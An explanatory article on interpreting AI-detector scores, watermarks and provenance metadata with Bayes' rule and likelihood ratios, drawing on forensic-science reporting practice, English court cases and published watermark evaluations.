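# Weighing uncertain evidence about where content came from: watermarks, metadata and AI-detector scores in decisions

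## What provenance signals are and how one signal changes a probability

A provenance signal is any cue about where a text, image or recording came from or how someone made it. The main kinds are hidden watermarks that AI generators put into their output, records of origin attached to a file, and detectors that score how much an item resembles AI output. Teachers, editors, courts and social media platforms use these signals. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reports that some people also post detector results online to shame writers and politicians they suspect of using AI. Every one of these signals is sometimes wrong, so anyone who relies on one has to judge how far it should change their mind. The standard tool for that judgement is Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory.

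Suppose a university instructor whose course forbids AI runs a student's essay through a detector advertised as "99% accurate", and the detector flags the essay as AI-written. The instructor can let the matter go, ask the student about the essay or file a misconduct complaint. The right choice depends on how probable it is that the student used AI, and that probability isn't necessarily 99%, even if the advertisement is honest.

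Companies that sell AI detectors often advertise high accuracy. Pangram advertises "99.8%+ accuracy" on text from OpenAI's GPT-5 in a banner above Spero's *What happens when an AI detector makes a mistake?* (2025). Some of these claims are false. In April 2025 the US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), acted against Workado, which had promoted its detector as "98 percent" accurate. Independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing.

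But even if the instructor's 99% is correct, accuracy is the share of all tested items that a detector classifies correctly, so it depends on which items are tested. If 1% of the essays in a pile are AI-written, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

### The signals

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a generator adds to content as it produces it. The pattern consists of slight changes to pixels or sound frequencies or, in text, a bias in word choice. A matching detector can then test for it. The best-known family of watermarks is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, describes the checking site that Google opened to the public in October 2026. A user uploads an image, video or audio file and gets one of two answers, "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". When the site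 fails, it usually misses AI-generated content. It recognises marks only from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, so it returns "Watermark not detected" for output from any other generator, and heavy editing or compression can remove a mark. Google acknowledges that false alarms also happen, in very rare cases. Text watermarks are more fragile. The Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, warn that paraphrasing can defeat all text watermarks and that these watermarks perform worse on short passages.

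Signed metadata is a digitally signed record of an item's origin and edits that travels with the file. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which users see as Content Credentials. A camera, an editing program or an AI generator writes and signs the record. A validator later checks that nobody has altered the file or the record since, and shows who signed it. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says Content Credentials are used for both AI and non-AI content, so one has to read the record to learn whether it indicates AI use. Typically, signed metadata fails because a screenshot or a re-save discards the record, but a signer can also sign a record that is false.

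Unsigned metadata is an older and much weaker signal. Cameras and photo software write it into image files in formats such as Exif and IPTC. No signature protects it, so anyone can change it, and a forged entry looks just like a genuine one.

An AI detector needs no cooperation from whoever made the content. It is a classifier trained to score a text or image, and the developer or the user chooses the cut-off that turns the score into a flag. Detectors can wrongly flag human work or miss AI-made work, and their error rates vary enormously between products. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers of English from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT, when practically every flag had to be false. The false positive rate, meaning the share of human-made items that a test wrongly flags, was 0.2% for one detector and 25% for another. Four detectors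 that rely on simple statistics of word predictability flagged nearly every document. Detectors also miss AI-made texts when they are short. The detection rate is the share of AI-made items that a test correctly flags, and none of the three detectors in *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reached 80% at any tested length from 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

People often confuse these mechanisms in public debate. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) read 49 US and EU legislative and policy documents and found that "watermarking" sometimes meant only hidden patterns and sometimes also included metadata and visible labels.

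### Four questions that people confuse

A signal is evidence about a particular question, and people who argue over a flagged item often have different questions in mind. They may be asking whether anyone used AI on it at all, whether AI generated all of it, whether it is what the person presenting it says it is, or whether its content is true.

Whether someone used AI, whether AI generated the content, and whether the content is deceptive are separate questions that can easily have different answers. A student who drafts an essay alone and lets a chatbot smooth the sentences has used AI, but AI did not generate the essay. A genuine photograph of a 2019 flood is deceptive when someone posts it as a picture of yesterday's storm, even though no AI was involved.

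Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested whether detectors can tell AI editing from AI drafting. They collected 642 abstracts of published papers, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash either rework each abstract or write a new one from the article, and scored all the abstracts with two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. For papers from 2013 to 2015, neither detector flagged any of the originals. Pangram flagged 64% of the reworked abstracts and 97% of the newly written ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 84%. A flag was therefore strong evidence that a model had worked on the text, but weak evidence of how much the model had written. The reworking went beyond correcting grammar, however, because the prompt asked for better prose that sounded more human.

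Asking the broader question can also produce more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes testing both products on application essays from before ChatGPT's release. The products labeled few of them "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" as AI use and accepted less confident results, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold.

Judging whether an item is what its presenter claims involves questions about the person as well as the text. Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026) sets out the steps from a flag to a finding of misconduct: the prose resembles AI output, an AI source produced it, this student used AI, and this student broke the rules. Each step needs further evidence. A student may have written an essay and still have used forbidden help, or may have used a grammar tool that the course allows. No provenance signal establishes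 whether content is true. Young and colleagues note that even validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true", and an essay that a student wrote without help may be full of errors.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

For now, the instructor only needs to know whether AI or the student wrote the essay. A detector's maker can measure how often it flags essays of known origin. The instructor has the reverse problem of working out an essay's origin from a flag. Real World Data Science's *OpenAI’s text classifier won’t calm fears about AI-written homework* (2023) made this point about an early OpenAI detector, and people still confuse the two problems.

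The prior probability is how probable a hypothesis is before anyone considers the signal. People often take it from the base rate, the share of AI-made items among all the items being tested, though that share is itself hard to estimate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. The posterior probability is how probable the hypothesis is given the signal.

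The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

To turn odds back into a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

Suppose the instructor's detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. A flag is then 90 times as probable for an AI-written essay as for a human one, a likelihood ratio of 90. With a base rate of 10%, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the posterior odds are 90 to 9, and the posterior probability is 91%. With a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, the posterior odds are 90 to 99, and the posterior probability is 48%. Counting essays gives the same result:

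| Base rate | AI-written essays in 1,000 | Correct flags | Human-written essays | False flags | Posterior after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 900 | 9 | 91% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 990 | about 10 | 48% |

In the bottom row, the detector classifies about 989 of the 1,000 essays correctly, so its maker can truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, yet more than half of the students it flags did nothing wrong. Most of its correct verdicts are human essays that it did not flag.

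A missing flag is evidence too. This detector leaves 10% of AI-written essays and 99% of human ones unflagged, so the likelihood ratio for a missing flag is about 0.1. At a 10% base rate, an unflagged essay has roughly a 1% chance of being AI-written.

The false positive rate is the denominator of a flag's likelihood ratio, so small changes in it change the ratio a lot. Schnell gives the example of a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. It catches more AI essays than the one above, but its likelihood ratio is only 19. At a 1% base rate, a flag from it means a 16% chance that the essay is AI-written, and at a 50% base rate, a flag from the same detector means a 95% chance. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), on exercises designed to expose copying from AI assistants, likewise says that the prior affects how one interprets a flag but not the test's threshold or error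 rates.

A likelihood ratio always compares two hypotheses, so confusing AI editing with AI drafting can lead to using the wrong ratio. In the experiment by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of the 306 older originals. That result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 1%, so the ratio for "a model reworked this" against "no model touched it" is probably 65 or more. For "a model wrote all of this" against "a model reworked the author's draft", the ratio is 97 to 64, or about 1.5. GPTZero's is about 2.2. An instructor who thought those last two hypotheses equally likely before seeing a Pangram flag should afterwards put the chance of a fully generated text at 60%.

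No ratio of this kind can raise the posterior probability to exactly 100%. Schnell observes that this would require an essay no human could have written, and ordinary prose is never like that. Even an ideal detector, using the exact probability of every text from each source, would make some errors where the two sources overlap. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, adds that an assessor generally does not know how the individual student writes, so the detector has to allow for the whole range of student styles. Garland argues that any useful detector judging a single finished text must therefore produce some false accusations. Their frequency has to be measured, since a longer text may carry more evidence and the overlap may be small in some settings and large in others.

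### Calibration

Many detectors display a percentage instead of a plain flag. Schnell imagines an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" and says the number could be a probability, a rescaled model score, a percentile, or the share of sentences that look like AI output. If it is a probability, one can ask how well calibrated it is, meaning how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. About 80% of the essays that a well-calibrated detector scores at 80% are AI-written.

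Researchers check a detector's calibration by sorting its scores into ranges and comparing the average score in each range with the actual share of AI texts. *SnapJudge* (2026) uses eight ranges for mathematical writing. In the lowest range, a detector that reads only the text gave an average score of 0.1%, although 3.2% of those texts were AI-made. The newer SnapJudge detector came closer, with an average score of 1.2% against a true share of 1.7%. Before computing these shares, the researchers weighted the AI samples to count as much as the human ones. This is sensible for comparing detectors on unequal samples, but it means the results describe calibration at a base rate of 50%.

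If the instructor's detector were perfectly calibrated on such a half-and-half mix, a score of 98% would mean odds of 49 to 1 that the essay was AI-written. Because the prior odds in the mix were even, the likelihood ratio would also be 49. For an essay with the same 98% score, the posterior probability would be 84% in a class where 10% of essays are AI-written and 33% in a class where 1% are.

This correction for the base rate assumes that the detector has the same error rates on the class's essays as on the test collection, but a difference in text length alone can change those rates. *How Short Is Too Short?* reports that a cut-off set to give a 5% false positive rate on 200-token texts gave a 1% rate on 10-token texts.

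## How forensic scientists weigh and combine evidence

For more than 40 years, forensic scientists have debated how to use likelihood ratios to report on DNA, glass, fibres and shoe marks. Like someone reporting a detector result, they give uncertain evidence to another person, who has to make the decision and usually knows more about the rest of the case.

### Who supplies which number

An expert who compares a bloodstain with a suspect's DNA knows how rare the DNA profile is, but usually knows little about the alibi or the witnesses, which are the court's job to judge. Forensic scientists therefore divide the application of Bayes' rule between the expert and the court, an arrangement they call evaluative reporting. The expert states a likelihood ratio for two explicit hypotheses, or "propositions", and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds and reaches the conclusion.

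The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommends this arrangement for every forensic discipline in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015). An international standard, ISO 21043, now covers the same subject. Its five parts deal with vocabulary, recovery of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, 2025). The interpretation part, ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), applies to both human judgement and statistical models, so in principle it also covers software that scores a recording for a court.

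Under the ENFSI guideline, the expert first agrees with the police, the prosecution or the defence on what is in dispute, then sets out at least two propositions that cannot both be true, usually one from each side's account. Before examining anything, the expert lists the possible results and assigns each a probability under each proposition. After the examination, the expert calculates the ratio of the two probabilities for the actual result, checks how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions, and reports it.

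Writing the probabilities down before seeing the result makes it harder to adjust expectations to fit it. ENFSI gives the example of a man accused of kicking in a double-glazed window. The expert expects many fragments from both panes on his clothes if he did it, but finds only two, both indistinguishable from the glass of one pane. The expert must not then switch to the easier question of whether those two fragments came from that pane. A "yes" would sound incriminating, even though the expert had expected far more glass if the allegation were true.

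Forensic scientists also distinguish between where a trace came from, what someone did, and whether it was a crime. In *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales reserves questions of criminal liability for the court. Going from a detector's flag to a finding of misconduct likewise involves separate questions about where the content came from, what the person did, and whether it was misconduct.

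If the suspect gives no account, the expert can assume an alternative explanation for the findings and disclose that assumption. Without an alternative explanation, experts cannot calculate the strength of the evidence. In such cases, the Forensic Science Regulator advises them not to write that the findings are "consistent with" an allegation, because the findings may be equally consistent with another explanation.

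### Putting the ratio into words

Experts may report the ratio as a number, in words, or both. ENFSI offers an example of a verbal scale, and the British regulator has a newer one for cases with limited data:

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: support for the first proposition | Forensic Science Regulator: the observations are ... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no more probable (up to about 3) |
| 2–10 | weak | slightly more probable (from about 3) |
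| 10–100 | moderate | more probable |
| 100–1,000 | moderately strong | much more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | strong | very much more probable |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | very strong | no term |
| above 1,000,000 | extremely strong | no term |

The detector in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 90, so its flag gives only "moderate" support for AI authorship.

The same phrase can stand for different ratios on different scales. In ENFSI's alternative set of phrases, "much more probable" means a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000, but on the regulator's scale it means one between 100 and 1,000. Readers should therefore never infer a number from the words, and the regulator tells experts not to do so either.

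The regulator also bases the precision of the ratio on the quality of the data. An expert with a large, relevant data set gives the ratio to two significant figures, or one if the ratio is below 10. An expert with limited data gives only an order of magnitude and the matching phrase. An expert who relies on experience alone uses the phrase and states that other experts may differ.

Some experts state outright that a particular gun fired a bullet, without giving a likelihood ratio. ISO 21043 permits such a "categorical" opinion when the examiner judges that the observations would be impossible under any alternative. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’*, object that this sets the denominator of the likelihood ratio to zero. The examiner has compared the bullet with test shots from only one seized gun, yet rules out every other gun in the world without testing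 it. They add that it is the court's job to declare the matter settled. The regulator's guidance is narrower than the ISO standard, allowing categorical opinions only to rule out a source or to classify a material when no plausible alternative remains.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose one person in a million has the DNA profile from a crime scene, and the suspect has it. A prosecutor tells the jury that there is only a one-in-a-million chance that somebody else left the DNA. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, also called transposing the conditional. The prosecutor has mistaken the probability that an unrelated innocent person would match for the probability that a person who matches is innocent. The second probability depends on how many other people could have left the DNA.

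If 10 million other people could have left the trace, about ten of them share the suspect's profile. With no other evidence against the suspect, the probability that he is the source is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

William Thompson and Edward Schumann, who named the prosecutor's fallacy in 1987, also described the opposite mistake, the defense attorney's fallacy. A lawyer commits it by arguing that a match is worthless because ten other people would match too. The match has still raised the probability that the defendant is the source from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 11, and independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would then raise it to 91%.

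An instructor commits the prosecutor's fallacy by reading a 1% false positive rate as a 1% chance that a flagged student is innocent. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, that chance was 52%.

### Two English appeals

Jurors who supply the prior odds could in theory do the whole calculation, and in *R v Adams* an English court let jurors attempt it. Denis Adams stood trial for rape on the basis of a DNA match, which the prosecution said would occur by chance once in 200 million. The victim had not picked him out at an identification parade, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The defence called a statistician, Peter Donnelly, to teach the jurors Bayes' rule so that they could weigh this evidence against the match.

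Suppose a juror starts with a 1 in 200,000 chance that Adams is guilty, based on the approximate number of men in the area. The juror thinks the failed identification is nine times as probable if Adams is innocent as if he is guilty, and the alibi twice as probable. The odds of guilt before the DNA evidence are then 1 to 3.6 million. A DNA match with a likelihood ratio of 200 million raises them to about 56 to 1, a 98% probability of guilt. The defence argued that the chance of a coincidental match might be as high as 1 in 2 million, which would lower that probability to 36%.

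The jury convicted Adams. In 1996 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the judge had not told jurors how to weigh the evidence if they preferred not to use Bayes' rule. The court also objected to the method itself, saying it "plunges the jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". It held that jurors should weigh evidence together, using common sense, and that any numbers they attached to an alibi would be personal judgements. A second jury, which also heard about Bayes' rule, convicted Adams again, and the court dismissed his second appeal.

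The court's worry about invented numbers is reasonable, but a juror who avoids numbers still has to weigh the alibi against the match. The illustration also shows why putting numbers on the evidence can help the accused. The ordinary evidence sounds feeble beside "200 million", but it can decide the case if the match is somewhat weaker than the prosecution claims.

In *R v T* (2010), a footwear examiner told a murder jury that there was "moderate" scientific support for the view that the defendant's Nike trainers had made marks at the scene. The examiner based this on a calculation that the jury never heard. About one in five shoes that reached the laboratory had the same sole pattern, which gave a factor of 5. The examiner then multiplied this by 10 for size, 2 for wear and 1 for damage, and got 100.

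The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It criticised the hidden calculation and held that experts should not use such a formula for footwear without reliable statistics on how common the shoes are. Shoes that reach a police laboratory may differ greatly from those in the general population, and sales figures suggested that this pattern was far rarer than one in five. Using a different reference population could therefore have made the ratio much larger, strengthening the evidence against the defendant.

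Many forensic scientists thought the court had drawn the wrong conclusion, since an expert who stops using the formula still has to judge how common the shoes are. In *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) call the belief that likelihood ratios need precise data an "age-old misconception". They argue that even a purely qualitative opinion should rest on how probable the findings are under each proposition. The regulator's 2026 rules allow this but require the expert to disclose the basis for the opinion. That disclosure would have exposed the one-in-five figure.

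### How laboratory error limits a match

The one-in-a-million figure for a DNA match covers only the chance of a coincidental match. ENFSI notes that it leaves out the possibility that a laboratory error linked the wrong person to the trace. William Thompson, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken worked out the consequences in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (2003).

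Let r be the random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person has the same profile. Let e be the chance that the laboratory reports a match between two profiles that in fact differ. Assume that it always reports a match when the suspect is the source. If the suspect isn't the source, a reported match can arise in two ways:

- The profiles really are the same by coincidence, with probability r.
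- The profiles differ and the laboratory makes an error, with probability (1 − r) × e.

The likelihood ratio for a reported match is therefore:

**LR = 1 / [r + (1 − r) × e]**

With r at 1 in a million and e at 1 in 1,000, the denominator is about 0.001001 and the ratio is 999. A juror who started at odds of 1 to 10,000 that the suspect is the source should end at about 1 to 10. If the juror ignored laboratory error, they would end at 100 to 1.

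More discriminating DNA tests barely help. If r falls to 1 in a billion, the ratio rises only from 999 to 1,000, because it can never exceed 1/e. To strengthen the evidence, the laboratory has to reduce its errors. It is harder to choose a value of e for a given case, since a laboratory's average error rate may not fit a sample that went through extra checks.

### Combining findings that share a cause

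Repeating a test can catch some errors, but not those that affect both tests, so the two results can be dependent. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that treating dependent findings as independent leads to "double-counting" and overstates the evidence.

A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows such dependence. Each uncertain fact is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its causes' states. Multiplying the matching probability from each table gives the probability of one complete scenario, and adding up the probabilities of the scenarios that fit the findings gives the probability of the findings.

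Suppose two laboratories test DNA from the same tube. The network has five nodes: whether the suspect left the stain, whether someone swapped the tube's contents with the suspect's reference sample, whether the DNA now in the tube has the suspect's profile, and the two test results. Arrows run from the first two nodes to the profile in the tube, and from that profile to each test result.

Let a swap have a probability of 0.0005, and let each laboratory have a further 0.0005 chance of wrongly reporting a match. Coincidence stays at 1 in a million. A single reported match then has a ratio of about 1,000, as before. If the suspect did not leave the stain, two reported matches can arise as follows:

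| Scenario | Probability | Chance that both tests report a match | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swapped the samples | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| No swap, but the real source shares the profile | about 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| No swap, and the profiles differ | about 0.9995 | 0.0005 × 0.0005 | 0.00000025 |
| Total | | | 0.00050125 |

If the suspect left the stain, both tests report a match with probability 1, so the ratio for the two matches together is 1 / 0.00050125, or about 2,000. Multiplying the two separate ratios would have given a million. The second test only doubles the strength of the evidence because it cannot detect a swap.

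If the second laboratory instead tests a separate sample, collected and labelled by someone else, a swap of one sample no longer affects the other, and the combined ratio rises to about 500,000. It still falls short of a million because a stranger who happened to share the profile would match both times.

### The dispute over whose likelihood ratio it is

A Bayesian network makes assumptions visible, but someone still has to choose the probabilities. Lund and Iyer, two statisticians at NIST, the US standards agency, build a broader criticism on this point in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). They argue that Bayes' rule describes how people should update their own odds with their own likelihood ratio, and that it does not justify multiplying a juror's prior odds by an expert's ratio.

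An expert's likelihood ratio can differ from a juror's because the denominator often averages over several alternatives, which they may weight differently. Suppose an unrelated man would match a DNA profile with probability 1 in a million and the suspect's brother with probability 1 in 1,000. An expert who ignores the brother reports a ratio of a million. A juror who thinks there is a 1% chance that the brother left the DNA, if the suspect didn't, should use a ratio of about 91,000.

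The likelihood ratio also depends on the choice of statistical model. Lund and Iyer took measurements of glass from a broken window and from a suspect, and found that the ratio changed substantially across models that fitted the reference data. They also compared simulated fingerprints. No similarity score exceeded 36 in 100,000 comparisons of different fingers, so the ratio for a score of 37 depends on how the analyst extrapolates beyond the data. They want experts to show the range of ratios that reasonable assumptions allow, starting with weak assumptions and adding stricter ones.

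Gittelson and colleagues call the first argument a straw man, because nobody had proposed that jurors adopt an expert's ratio without question. Jurors hear how the expert reached it, listen to the cross-examination, and then accept, reject or adjust it. They also deny that a likelihood ratio has a "true value" that the expert's figure could deviate from, because the ratio describes someone's state of knowledge. Gittelson and colleagues regard sensitivity analysis as good practice, but note that modelling choices often account for only a small part of the possible variation.

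Other defenders of the ratio rely on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose the strength of evidence depends only on x and y, the probabilities of the evidence under the two hypotheses. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as the result of a coin toss, with probability θ under both hypotheses changes these to θx and θy, but the strength should stay the same. Only a function of x/y stays the same for every θ. Good's argument is a strong reason to express evidence as a ratio, but it assumes x and y are already known, and the NIST criticism is about how people choose them.

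The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that jurors must form their own view and that experts should explain their assumptions. They still disagree about whether a single figure is enough, which depends on the data. Lund and Iyer themselves expect little disagreement over plentiful DNA from one or a few people. When the data are more limited, giving a range is more honest. *Communicating uncertainty*, from LRCFS, a forensic research centre in Dundee, gives an example in which fibres provide "between 10 to 100 times more support" for one account than for another.

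### How well lay people understand the ratio

Explaining a likelihood ratio in court helps only if jurors can follow the explanation. In Thompson and Schumann's experiments, arguments containing the prosecutor's or the defense attorney's fallacy misled many students. Kristy Martire and colleagues reported in 2013 that when an expert said in words that evidence weakly supported guilt, people often became less inclined to believe the defendant guilty. Even weak support, such as a ratio of 5, should raise the odds of guilt. ENFSI warns experts about this misreading and asks them to add an explanation where it might occur.

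Researchers have not established which format for expressing the strength of evidence people understand best. They have tested numerical ratios, match probabilities and phrases such as "moderate support". They have rarely tested the kind of sentence that the British regulator now recommends, which compares how probable the observations are under two propositions. Courts are therefore adopting this wording without good evidence that jurors understand it.

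### What carries over to provenance signals

Much of this practice would also work for provenance signals. Before running a detector, an instructor can write down both hypotheses, that the student wrote the essay and that an AI did, and ask how often the detector flags each kind of essay. A detector company can report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the instructor, who knows the class. Handling errors limit the likelihood ratio here too, as they do in laboratories. If a signal has a one-in-a-million chance of a coincidental match but staff upload the wrong file once in 1,000 checks, the ratio is again about 1,000.

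Gittelson and colleagues rely on cross-examination to reveal the assumptions behind an expert's likelihood ratio, but someone who pastes an essay into a detector's website usually has no expert to question. The case for publishing a range is therefore stronger for commercial detectors than for courtroom experts.

Forensic scientists also have more stable reference data. DNA profile frequencies in a population change slowly, so a laboratory can use the same tables for years. AI generators change within months. Suppose a new generator cuts a detector's detection rate from 90% to 45%, while its false positive rate stays at 1%. The likelihood ratio for a flag falls from 90 to 45, so a flag is still useful evidence. The ratio for a missing flag rises from 0.1 to about 0.56, so the lack of a flag is now only weak evidence that a person wrote the essay.

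Yang, Sun and colleagues applied likelihood ratios to cloned voices in *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (2025). They measured vowel resonances in recordings of six speakers and in clones of those speakers' voices made by two commercial generators. For one speaker, a single vowel separated real from cloned speech with an error rate of about 6%, against 38% for long-term pitch. The researchers suggest that current generators may reproduce that vowel poorly. If so, a later generator could remove the difference, and ratios based on the old recordings would no longer apply.

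Detectors change too. Afroze points out in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (2026) that the version of a forensic system that researchers validated may differ from the one that produced the evidence in a case.

The human side of the comparison is also uncertain, because no census exists of how people write and a detector's false positive rate can depend on who wrote the text and how long it is. A company that followed the Forensic Science Regulator's rules would therefore name the generators and writers in its tests. Because the data are so limited, it would report the ratio only to an order of magnitude.

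## What a watermark or a metadata record is worth as evidence

Watermark designers can often calculate how often an item without the mark would pass the test by coincidence, whereas forensic scientists have to estimate their equivalent rate from reference collections. The calculated rate is usually tiny, but it is only part of the denominator of a likelihood ratio, because human-made content can also carry a mark that somebody forged or an editing tool left there. With signed metadata, the main risk is that a statement with a valid signature is false.

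### The green-list test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first watermarks for text from language models. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then drawing one. Just before each draw, a program feeds the previous token into a secret formula, which puts a share g of the vocabulary on a "green list", and then raises the probabilities of the green tokens. The list changes with each previous token, so readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone who has the formula can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

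A writer who knows nothing about the lists should pick a green token about a fraction g of the time, or gT times in a text of T tokens. The test compares the actual count with that expectation:

**z = (green count − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))**

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For a text of 200 tokens with g = 0.25, the expected count is 50 and the standard deviation is about 6.1. If the text has 75 green tokens, z is about 4.1. On the normal curve, an unmarked text would score that high with a probability of about 0.00002, which is the test's p-value. (The normal curve is slightly too thin this far out. An exact binomial calculation gives about 0.00006.)

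Neither number is the probability that a human wrote the text. The p-value is the chance of 75 or more green tokens if the text has no mark. Reading it as the chance that the author was human is the prosecutor's fallacy again. Kirchenbauer and colleagues come close to this when they conclude, from an example in which 28 of 36 tokens are green, that they are "extremely certain" a machine wrote the text. So many green tokens would occur by chance with a probability of 6 in 100 trillion, which rules out coincidence but not a copied mark.

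To get a likelihood ratio, one also needs to know how many green tokens a marked text would contain. Suppose that marked text is 40% green and, for simplicity, that tokens are independent. The likelihood ratio for exactly 75 green tokens out of 200 is then

**(0.40 / 0.25)⁷⁵ × (0.60 / 0.75)¹²⁵ ≈ 1,600**

If the watermark were stronger, so that marked text was 50% green, we would expect about 100 green tokens in a marked text, and 75 would be almost as surprising for marked text as for unmarked text. The same calculation then gives a ratio of less than 4. The p-value is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on what marked text looks like. In the second case, the most likely explanation may be one that neither hypothesis covers, such as a marked text that someone has partly rewritten.

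A user who sees only "watermark detected" has to rely on average rates. With g = 0.5 and a cut-off of z = 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of marked 200-token texts, and the theoretical false positive rate was 3 in 100,000. A detection therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 33,000. This ratio is an average over all texts above the cut-off, so a text that barely passes can be much weaker evidence.

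### SynthID-Text and its Bayesian score

Google's watermark for Gemini's text, SynthID-Text, uses a tournament instead of a green list (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). A secret key and the last four tokens determine a set of scoring functions, each of which gives every possible next token a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the program draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities and pairs them up. The candidate with the higher score under the first function wins each pair, with ties broken at random. The program then pairs up the winners and repeats the process with the second function and then the third, and the last candidate left becomes the next token. Google's experiments mostly used 30 functions.

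This leaves a weaker trace when the text is more predictable. If C is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same token, a first-round winner scores 1 with probability (3 − C)/4. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "My favorite tropical fruit is" with mango (50%), lychee (30%), papaya (15%) or durian (5%). C is 0.365, so the winner scores 1 about 66% of the time, compared with 50% in unmarked text. If the model were certain of the next word, C would be 1 and the winner would score 1 only half the time, leaving no trace. Computer code and stock phrases are hard to watermark because they are so predictable.

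The simplest detector averages all the 0s and 1s. The Bayesian detector instead asks how probable the whole pattern is in marked and in unmarked text, and applies Bayes' rule:

**log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds**

The detector then converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The calculation is easy for unmarked text, since every 0 and every 1 has a probability of one half. For marked text, the probabilities depend on how predictable each word was to the model. The detector doesn't run the model, so its developers estimate these probabilities from a training collection of marked and unmarked texts.

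The score is thus a posterior probability with a prior built in. Omidi and colleagues say that the developers estimate this prior from labelled data, while *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026) sets it at 0.5, following Google's paper. Users need to know which prior was used, because a score of 0.9 means a likelihood ratio of 9 if the prior is 50%, but 81 if it is 10%. An editor who thinks that 5% of submissions carry the mark should put the probability that a submission with this score carries it at 32% in the first case and 81% in the second.

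The Bayesian detector found 85% of watermarked 400-token texts from one of Google's smaller models at a false positive rate of 1%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 85. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version that returns no verdict when the score is unclear, which lowers the error rate on the remaining texts.

Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) argue in *TextSeal* that the Bayesian detector's learned score has no guaranteed false positive rate and degrades on text unlike its training data, and that outsiders can't audit it. They prefer a test with a formula for the p-value. They are promoting a rival watermark, and they couldn't reproduce Google's results with their own version of the detector, so their measurements of its weaknesses may not apply to Google's. Still, the objection about training text is serious, because a likelihood ratio is only as reliable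 as the model of marked and unmarked text behind it.

### Advertised and actual false positive rates

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check so far. It covers nine watermarks for text and images, including SynthID-Text, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude, and textGrain, which OpenAI offers to programmers who use its models. The researchers reconstructed parts of the companies' detectors because they are not fully public. At an advertised false positive rate of 1%, many detectors flagged far more than 1% of unmarked items, and in the worst case more than 40%.

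One reason a watermark detector can wrongly flag more human text than advertised is the secret key. Many guarantees about the false positive rate hold only on average over all the keys a provider might have drawn, but a provider draws one key and uses it for everything. Dao and colleagues give the example of a scheme that never flags human text with 90% of keys but flags 10% of it with the rest. The average false positive rate is 1%, as advertised, but a provider that draws one of the worse keys has a rate of 10%. Some of textGrain's keys had rates well above 1%, even though the average across its keys was close to 1%.

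SynthID's Bayesian detector has no formula for its false-positive rate, so its cut-off comes from running it on a sample of unmarked text and holds only for similar text. On Python code, the false-positive rate exceeded the advertised one with every key that Dao and colleagues tried. This supports Meta's complaint, but a formula doesn't guarantee the advertised rate either, because the problem with keys affects almost all the schemes that have one.

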